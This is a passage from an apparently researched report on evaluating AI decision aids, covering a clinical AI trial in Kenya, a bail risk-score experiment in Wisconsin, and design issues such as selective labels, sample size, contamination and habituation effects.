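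Patients did not report a clear difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23), but Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor measure of quality. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Many people probably come expecting a prescription and are satisfied when they get one.

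OpenAI funded the study and selected the physician raters, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding the raters helps protect the main comparison from bias, but it doesn't protect the choice of what to measure or emphasise.

### AI graders found larger gains than physicians

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the visits with the same instructions. Newer models have since replaced both. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult, according to each grader.

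| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models may have been biased in favour of the tool, as Korom and colleagues note. AI Consult runs on an OpenAI model, and clinicians with access could revise their notes until that model no longer flagged problems. A related model would then tend to rate those notes favourably, whether or not the patient had received better care.

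Another explanation is that the models graded more consistently, since inconsistent grading makes real differences look smaller. Suppose AI Consult truly lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%, a reduction of 25%. A grader who randomly misjudges one visit in five would report 44% and 38%, a reduction of 14%. The models agreed with individual physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, which supports this explanation.

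The differences between categories fit bias in the models' grading somewhat better than greater consistency. The physicians were at least as inconsistent about diagnosis as about history, so more consistent graders should have found a larger gain in both. But the models' estimates were far higher than the physicians' for history, which depends most on what the clinician writes down, and only slightly higher for diagnosis. The physicians' estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right. A grader from another company would have been a useful check, because a grader can agree with others on individual visits and still favor one group.

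### A randomised trial that counted treatment failures

A trial with patients' health as its main outcome began enrolling four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learned from the alerts would also apply that learning to patients seen without them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

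The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians from a panel of six decided which events counted as treatment failure. The patients, callers and panel didn't know whether the clinician had used AI. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

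Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

The odds of treatment failure were 8% higher with AI in the raw counts but 23% lower after adjustment. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

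An uneven mix of clinics is the most likely reason for the reversal, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss it. Chance had placed the two groups of clinicians very unevenly. The clinic in Kawangware contributed 329 patients with AI and 24 without it, while the one called Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly compares clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

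| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

AI reduces the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic largely removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

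The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is based on few events. The 196 failures average about 12 per clinic and 2 per clinician, and 24 patients in one group at a clinic are too few to estimate the effect of AI there precisely. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier study, would have made the groups more alike and the result less dependent on adjustment.

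### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record, and all three differences were highly statistically significant. If half the notes without AI reached a given rating, about 63% would reach it with AI.

Specific decisions did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, clinicians made the right choice about antibiotics for 42% with AI and 46% without it. With AI, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real improvement.

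The one sign of a change in prescribing was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI. Running the model cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The tool added little time to consultations. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although a comparison of all the durations suggested slightly longer visits with AI (p = 0.031). In the earlier study, the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians may have become quicker at dealing with alerts, or the two studies may have measured time differently. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

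For 1,000 red alerts, the panel judged both the advice and the response:

| Judgement | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified for 716 of the alerts. Clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of the advice. In most of these, the clinician probably fixed one problem and left another. Counting only outright rejections would miss most of this underreliance.

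Serious harm was too rare to compare between the groups. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The panel attributed none of these events to the tool.

### Why patients may not have benefited measurably

The size of the trial explains much of the result. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The rate without AI was 2.0%, as planned, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. Their assumption that AI would halve the rate was unrealistic. In the 2025 study, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only about 15%. If treatment failures fell in proportion, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or 3 fewer per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range of uncertainty. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference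 would take about 139,000 people.

Even that proportional fall may be optimistic, because correcting an error prevents a failure only if the error would have caused it. Many patients recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. For example, a child with a cold gets better even if the diagnosis is wrong. Some seriously ill patients get worse even when they are diagnosed correctly.

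It is also plausible that AI improved clinicians' notes but not their care. That would explain why ratings were higher while decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure were unchanged. However, the lower spending on antibiotics is evidence against AI having changed only the notes. The data fit a mixture of some real improvement in care and a larger improvement in documentation.

Clinicians also acted on too little of the advice. They fully followed fewer than one red alert in five, and the trial did not add incentives to use the tool. Coaching appeared to help in the 2025 study, where treatment errors fell by 4% during the first month and by 13% after coaching began, although Penda was also improving the software and clinicians were gaining experience. A newer model would not by itself get clinicians to follow the advice, since most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already appropriate, but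 it might catch some of the errors that GPT-4o had marked green.

The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. All the clinics had the on-request version in 2024, and many of the clinicians had probably used one of the two versions before the trial. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If clinicians in the group without AI had already formed such habits, the difference between the groups would have been smaller. Penda's regular audits and feedback may also have left less room for improvement than at other clinics.

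The 14-day follow-up was long enough for most infections, which were the most common reason for a visit, but too short for many other conditions. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, a trial like this one might well have recorded a successful treatment. Longer follow-up would capture such cases but show a benefit only if AI leads clinicians to find more of these conditions. In this trial, clinicians with AI did not find more cases of high blood pressure, the most common chronic condition tracked.

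## Judges: measuring decisions when the right answer is only partly seen

Researchers in Kenya could phone patients and ask whether they had recovered, but when a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score in real bail decisions, and its data led to a method for comparing judges' decisions with and without the score despite these missing outcomes.

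### The score and the experiment

Shortly after an arrest, the defendant has a first hearing before a court commissioner, whom most of the research papers call a judge. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free. The judge mainly considers the risks that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

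The Public Safety Assessment estimates these risks from the defendant's age and criminal history. It is a fixed formula that adds up points, far simpler than the language models in the medical studies, and it doesn't use race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

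In the county's experiment, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff printed the score for the judge only if the case number was even. Only that employee knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either arm, and the assignment was effectively random. In both arms, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

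The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analyses cover 1,891 people from its first year, about 40% of all cases, with 12 months of follow-up. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 defendants when they did not see the score and 705 of 948 when they did, so the score did not make judges harsher or more lenient overall. It did change which defendants got signature bonds. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had.

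### How the decision hides the outcome

A judge can make two kinds of error. One is a missed risk, where the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again. The other is unnecessary bail, where the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond. Court records show missed risks but not unnecessary bail. Even when a defendant pays, goes home and behaves well, this doesn't show that bail was unnecessary, because the fear of losing the money may have caused the good behaviour.

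Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases reveal the right answer. Counting only the visible errors would favour harshness, and a judge who imposed cash bail on everyone would have a perfect record. Lending has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with loan data that included repayment records only for approved applicants.

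### An unknown share that cancels out

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can still compare the two arms. Let S be the share of all defendants who would have no new arrest if they received a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or cash bail, so:

S = share with a signature bond and no new arrest + share with unnecessary bail

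Court records show the first share, which we can call R. Unnecessary bail is therefore S − R. Nobody knows S, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. The difference in unnecessary bail is then:

(S − R with the score) − (S − R without it) = R without the score − R with it

S no longer appears. The table shows the calculation with the counts that Imai and colleagues report for new arrests. The last two rows use two guesses for S.

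| Share of all defendants | Without the score | With the score | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (missed risk) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (R) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |
| Unnecessary bail if S is 60% | 7.6% | 6.9% | −0.7 |
| Unnecessary bail if S is 70% | 17.6% | 16.9% | −0.7 |

The estimated amount of unnecessary bail depends heavily on the guess, but the difference between the arms does not. With both kinds of error combined, the error rate is about 1.7 points lower with the score (1.07 plus 0.67 before rounding). The total number of errors in either arm remains unknown.

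The same calculation for all three outcomes, with 95% intervals based on the raw counts, gives:

| Outcome | Change in missed risks | Change in unnecessary bail | Change in all errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to 8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to 5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the raw counts are still compatible with an improvement or a deterioration of several points. The 2025 journal version of their paper has a reversed sign in the text just before the theorem, but the theorem is correct.

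### What the comparison assumes

The cancellation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so that a person with a signature bond behaves the same way whether or not the judge saw the score. Otherwise S differs between the arms and doesn't cancel. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who tells the defendant about the score, which might change how the defendant behaves.

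The assumption could fail in at least two other ways. First, the prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the score, according to the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). A defence lawyer might warn a client with a high score not to miss a hearing. Second, the recommendation also covered supervision, but the analysis leaves out conditions such as monitoring and drug tests. If the score led judges to order more check-ins for people on signature bonds, arrests could change with no change in bail. There is no evidence that either effect was large.

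Cases must not influence one another either. A judge who learns from the score in even-numbered cases might apply what they learned in odd-numbered ones, which would make the arms look more alike. Restricting the analysis to each defendant's first arrest only partly solves this problem, because the same judges still decided cases in both arms.

The method does not require researchers to know everything the judge knew. This is a major advantage because a judge may react to a remark in court that does not appear in any database.

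### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The experiment had no arm in which the score alone determined the decision, but researchers can calculate the score's recommendation for every defendant and see where it differs from the judge's decision. Where the two agree, their errors are the same, so only the disagreements matter for comparing them.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without seeing the score, and 700 of the decisions match the score's recommendation. In another 200 cases, the score recommends cash bail but the judge gives a signature bond, and 60 of these people have a new arrest. Researchers can see all 200 outcomes, so they know that following the score would have avoided 60 missed risks and added 140 cases of unnecessary bail. In the other 100 cases, the score recommends a signature bond but the judge imposes cash bail. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved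 on a signature bond, so researchers calculate the results for both extremes, assuming first that none of them would have had a new arrest and then that all of them would have.

| Errors by the score alone, compared with the judge | If none of the 100 would have a new arrest | If all 100 would |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | 60 fewer | 40 more |
| Unnecessary bail | 40 more | 140 more |
| All errors | 20 fewer | 180 more |

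The true values lie between the two columns. The data can't show whether the score makes more errors in total, but they show that it causes more unnecessary bail. The range for total errors is 200 cases wide, twice the number of unknown cases. It would shrink to a single value only if the score never recommended a signature bond where the judge imposed cash bail.

These numbers are invented but resemble those in Dane County, where the score was harsher than judges who had not seen it in 20.7% of cases and more lenient in 9.4%. Having two arms narrows the bounds further. The people for whom the score recommends a signature bond are alike in both arms, but judges may release different numbers of them. D'Amour explains that researchers can combine the larger observed share of people with a new arrest from one arm with the larger observed share without one from the other, leaving fewer cases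 unknown.

The real results followed the pattern in the example. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for all three outcomes, following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did. The difference in missed risks was generally not significant. When the outcome was violent crime, following the score alone would also have led to significantly more total errors.

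They also tried to identify when judges should see the score. For new crimes, the best rule they found showed it only for defendants with fairly high scores and the violence flag. This rule lowered the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

The same method can test an algorithm that was not part of the experiment. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. Llama 3 also did not see the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, so the judges may have done better only because they knew more.

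### Differences between groups of defendants

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. The score appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes and to have little effect on racial differences. These findings are uncertain, as the raw counts show.

| Defendants | Signature bond without the score | Signature bond with the score | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
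|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 (−2.9 to 12.4) |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% | −1.9 (−6.4 to 2.7) |
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% | +1.0 (−4.8 to 6.8) |
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% | −1.7 (−7.0 to 3.6) |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points, but the data included only 400 women, so chance could easily explain the increase. Judges' error rates did not change significantly in any of the four groups.

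Relying on the score alone would have treated the groups less evenly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the increase in unnecessary bail was especially large for non-white defendants, for whom the score also made significantly more errors overall in predicting new crimes and violent crimes. For white defendants and for women, the increase was not significant when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. A formula can have these effects without using race, because criminal records differ between groups.

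### The full trial

The complete data confirmed that the score changed judges' decisions modestly and had almost no effect on outcomes. Griffin and colleagues report that among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime before their case ended was 28% with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

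One of two tentative explanations from Griffin and colleagues is that the score ranked people poorly, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the score would look weaker than it was, which is the selective labels problem again.

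Their other explanation is that cash bail deters few people. They estimate only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. At that rate, moving an extra 13% of a group to cash bail would lower its rate of new crime by only about 0.65 points, so even an excellent score could have had only a small effect on crime through such decisions.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody.

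### What counts as a good bail decision

A judge deciding on bail has to do more than predict behaviour correctly. The defendant has not been convicted, and cash bail can keep them in jail. Imai and colleagues note that some states require judges to weigh both the risk of new crime and the risk of missing court, while New York's statute focuses on missing court. A simple error rate doesn't account for any of this, and it counts jailing a harmless person for a week the same as releasing someone who commits a violent crime.

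Weighting the errors answers part of the objection. The fraud researchers could base their weights on money, but choosing weights for bail decisions requires a moral judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate which system does better at each possible weight. In the 1,000-case example, suppose one case of unnecessary bail counts as much as 1.5 missed risks. In the column most favourable to the score, it has 60 fewer missed risks than the judge but 40 more cases of unnecessary bail, so the two systems tie. If unnecessary bail is given any more weight, the judge does better whatever the hidden outcomes are.

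In the real data, judges without the score did better than the score alone if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Someone who considers a missed violent crime twice as bad as unnecessary bail should therefore prefer the judges, but if they consider it ten times as bad, the data are inconclusive. The data did not favour the score alone at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

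D'Amour points out that explicit weights are particularly useful when different errors harm different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan, and an applicant is harmed by a wrongful rejection. The method cannot determine whose harm should count for more.

Weighting also leaves a deeper problem, because it ignores what cash bail achieves. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups:

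| New arrest after release without cash bail? | New arrest after cash bail? | Effect of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unnecessary |
| Yes | No | Prevents the arrest |
| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference |
| No | Yes | Causes the arrest |

The earlier method counts cash bail as correct in both the second and third rows, although it helps only in the second. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail deters about 5% of defendants, most of the cash bail decisions counted as correct did not help. The newer framework can assign different values to the four groups, but it requires a stronger assumption, that researchers have all the relevant information the judge had. They could not assume this in Dane County, where judges heard from lawyers.

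### The same score with harsher judges

The assumption is more plausible in Utah, where members of the same research team ran a related trial with 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the score.

The score's recommendations were about equally lenient in both places, favouring release without cash bail for 63.5% of defendants in Dane County and 66% in Utah. But without the score, Dane County's judges gave signature bonds to 75% of defendants, while Utah's released only 18% without cash bail. With the score, Utah's figure rose to 24%.

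The score appears to have helped in Utah, based on applying the cancellation argument to the percentages that Imai and colleagues report. With the score, the share of all defendants whom judges released without cash bail and who had a new arrest within two years rose from 2.2% to 3.0%. The share released without a new arrest rose from 16.1% to 20.6%, so unnecessary bail fell by about 4.5 points. If both kinds of error count equally, the score lowered judges' error rate by about 3.6 points (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 5.3). The score is beneficial overall as long as unnecessary bail counts at least about a fifth as much as a release followed by a new arrest.

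This doesn't show that the score picked out the right people. Most defendants in Utah were not arrested again, so almost any prompt that led such strict judges to release more people would have reduced errors on this measure.

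## How the designs differ and what each can show

The table lists one main study from each of the seven cases. The fraud row covers the follow-up study, the Kenya row covers the trial that measured patient outcomes, and the bail row covers the first year of the Dane County experiment.

| Case | Participants | Cases | Unit randomised | Arms | Main measure | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
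| Fraud review | 3 analysts | Stored payments | Payment | Data alone; with score; with real or placebo explanations | Percent Dollar Regret | For this team, explanations took time and brought no detectable gain |
| Chest X-rays | 227 radiologists | Stored X-rays | X-ray | X-ray alone; with AI; with clinical history; with both | Agreement with experts | An AI that outperformed most radiologists did not measurably improve their average performance |
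| Written cases (2023) | 50 physicians | Vignettes | Physician | Usual references, with or without GPT-4 | Rubric score | GPT-4 did not raise scores greatly on cases like these |
| Planted errors | 44 physicians | Vignettes | Physician | Sound advice; advice with errors in half the cases | Diagnostic score | Trained physicians do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice |
| Emergency care | Physicians in two units | 1,138 live patients | None | Unit with the tool; unit without it | Use, waiting times and safety | Physicians opened the tool less as shifts and weeks went by |
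| Primary care in Kenya | 103 clinical officers | 9,347 live patients | Clinician | With and without AI Consult | Treatment failure within 14 days | A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible |
| Bail | Judges in one county | 1,891 live defendants | Defendant's case | With and without the score | Errors in bail decisions | The score changed some decisions but not detectably the number of errors |

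Researchers can show several professionals the same stored case and compare each answer with a reference answer. They can rarely do this with live cases, but they can find out what happened afterwards to the people affected.

### The decision and the metric

A designer chooses the decision that the aid should improve, then a metric that should change if that decision improves. In Kenya, ratings of 2,000 clinical notes were enough to show a clear difference, but 9,347 patients were too few to show clearly whether the aid affected treatment failure.

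Outcomes also cost more to measure. Agweyu and colleagues had research assistants keep calling daily when a patient did not answer. Two physicians independently reviewed each reported event, and a third decided when they could not agree. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, or about $190 for the whole AI arm, so the software was probably one of the cheapest parts of the trial.

Treatment failure is a composite outcome: it combines several kinds of event. This gives researchers more events to count, but a return visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death. Agweyu and colleagues regard the choice of outcome for a general-purpose tool in primary care as an open question. Measures for a single disease miss most of what such a tool does, and a trial that counts only deaths and hospital admissions would need more patients than most researchers can recruit.

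### Stored or live cases

Studies that use stored cases are cheap to run, and researchers can set the base rate, repeat a case or plant an error. Live cases include the blurred photographs and interruptions that stored sets leave out, but researchers lose much of their control. In the Kenyan study, for example, researchers screened 17,626 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. They excluded 306 because clinicians from both arms had treated them. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in the control arm access to the AI.

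Abaluck and colleagues tested a language model with live patients at two Nigerian clinics. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from the model. Physicians at the clinics, who saw the same patients, assessed the plans without knowing which ones the health workers had written with AI. Comparing plans for the same patient controls for differences between patients. But a physician has to see every patient, and because the physicians also treated the patients, the design can't show how anyone would have fared under either plan. Health workers may also take less care over a first plan when they know feedback is coming.

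### Who takes part

Professionals who volunteer for a study may differ from their colleagues. Enthusiasts may use an aid more than others would, which would exaggerate its benefit. Confident, skilled clinicians may be more willing to let researchers examine their work, and they have less to gain from the aid. In the Kenya trial, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to take part, and the researchers excluded another 570 because the clinicians who saw them had not agreed to join.

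Including everyone at a workplace largely solves the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, if an ethics board allows it. Otherwise, researchers can compare the volunteers' past records with their colleagues' to see how unusual the volunteers are.

People may also work more carefully when they know someone will check the results. If researchers observe both arms equally, much of this effect cancels out in the comparison. But people in the control arm may perform better than usual, which leaves less for the AI to improve. Researchers can check for this by comparing the control arm's results with routine records from before the study. A similar check in the chest X-ray experiment was reassuring. Clinicians' awareness of the AI is harder to deal with, because they can always tell whether it is on the screen.

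### Comparison arms

The basic design compares professionals who have the aid with professionals who use whatever they normally use. Adding arms can show why the aid helped or failed to help, but it leaves fewer people in each arm. Dividing 100 physicians into four arms instead of two, for example, increases the margin of error for a comparison between any two arms by about 40%. Measuring the AI alone is usually much cheaper, because researchers can run it on the same cases without recruiting anyone.

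*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) treats a comparison arm as optional in early studies that test whether a tool is safe and usable. Such studies are usually too small to show whether the tool works better than normal practice, and researchers can often estimate unassisted performance from existing data.

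### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise cases, professionals or whole workplaces. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published since 2023. Researchers randomised individual decision-makers in 189 of them, decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Most of the others compared the same people before and after they received AI. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked.

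Randomising cases requires the fewest people, because everyone serves as their own comparison. The median trial of this kind had about 28 decision-makers, compared with about 100 when researchers randomised the decision-makers themselves.

The drawback of randomising visits is contamination, which occurs when the AI affects decisions in the arm without it. Suppose clinicians make errors in 40% of visits without AI and 30% with it. After a month, they have learned to avoid some of the mistakes that the AI flags, and their error rate in unassisted visits has fallen to 35%. The trial will then find a difference of 5 points instead of 10, and it needs about four times as many visits to detect the smaller difference. Contamination can also exaggerate a benefit. If the clinicians instead come to depend on the AI and make errors in 45% of visits without it, the difference grows to 15 points.

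Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians for this reason. Contamination was still possible, because clinicians in different arms shared clinics and could discuss cases. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues tested whether having the score in earlier cases affected judges' later decisions and found no evidence that it did. However, Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

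Randomising whole clinics would reduce contamination between colleagues, but chance differences between clinics would then affect the result much more, and the study would need many more patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For independent patients, the number needed in each arm is:

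n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The failure rates give (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 1,375. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 10,800 patients per arm.

Patients who share a clinician are not independent, because some clinicians have better results than others. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. If each clinician sees m patients, the required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

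design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The Kenyan trial had about 91 patients per clinician. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9, so the trial needs about 20,500 patients per arm, nearly twice as many as it would need with no correlation.

| Fall in failures to detect | Patients per arm, if independent | Patients per arm, with clustering | Clinicians per arm |
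|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 48 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 | 225 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 60,200 | 660 |

The first row is close to the trial that Agweyu and colleagues ran. They assumed a smaller design effect of 1.5 and allowed for losing 10% of patients. The last row matches the fall in errors in Penda's earlier study and requires about 120,000 patients in total.

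A longer trial with the same clinicians would not have been enough. Each additional patient a clinician sees adds less information, and all of one clinician's patients together never provide more than 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, independent patients would. The roughly 51 clinicians in each arm could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 5,100 independent patients, less than half of the 10,800 needed to detect a fall to 1.5%. Reader studies have a similar limit, which adding more images can't overcome.

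Randomising Penda's 16 clinics would have given the study less statistical power. With 584 patients per clinic and the same correlation within clinics, the design effect would be 6.8. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 74,000 patients from 126 clinics in each arm.

### Training

Testing professionals without training them shows what happens when an employer introduces the software that way. Training them first shows more of what the software can achieve, but the results then apply only to workplaces that provide similar training. Training can also take much longer than the experiment, as it did in the first Lahore trial.

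Training also affects when researchers should start counting results. Vasey and colleagues point out that users adjust their trust in a tool as they gain experience with it, so studying this early can help researchers decide when to begin collecting data in a larger trial. Leaving out the first weeks gives a better estimate of the tool's long-term effect, but it also excludes any harm that occurs while people are learning to use it.

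### Learning, fatigue and carry-over

A short study measures how people respond to a tool when it is new, and their response may change. They may learn when to trust it, grow tired of its alerts or start accepting its advice without checking. Using the tool can also change how they later work without it (carry-over). Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed examined such changes, although every trial included people who used the AI more than once.

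Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes. Suppose researchers measure physicians' accuracy three months into a trial:

| Access to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time today | 78% |
| Throughout the three months | 74% |
| Throughout, but not today | 66% |

- The **global effect** compares constant access with no access: 74 − 70, or +4 points.
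- The **immediate effect** compares first-time access with no access: 78 − 70, or +8 points.
- The **habituation effect** compares constant access with first-time access: 74 − 78, or −4 points.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: 66 − 70, or −4 points.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. An ordinary two-arm trial would find only the 4-point gain and miss that the tool had initially helped twice as much and that physicians had become worse at working without it. When a benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only for decisions where it is most likely to help. When a tool does harm at first and helps later, they suggest a simpler interface, or practice before people use it on real cases. They also recommend interviews, because the trial results can't show whether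 a benefit faded through overreliance or because people had started to ignore the tool.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, some receive it on staggered dates, and the rest lose it on staggered dates. On any date, researchers can compare people who have just received or just lost the AI with those who have always or never had it. A standard stepped wedge trial includes only the group that receives the AI on staggered dates, so it can't measure the skilling effect.

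Randomising each decision can give a biased estimate of the global effect. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, and people who see its advice on every case gradually come to switch to its answer on 20 more cases in 100. Of those 20 answers, 16 become right and 4 become wrong, a gain of 12 points. If people see advice on only half their cases, the habit may grow half as strong, and the gain will be only 6 points. The trial then underestimates the benefit of giving people the AI all the time. Alert fatigue makes the trial overestimate the benefit, because people who see half as many bad alerts tire of them less.

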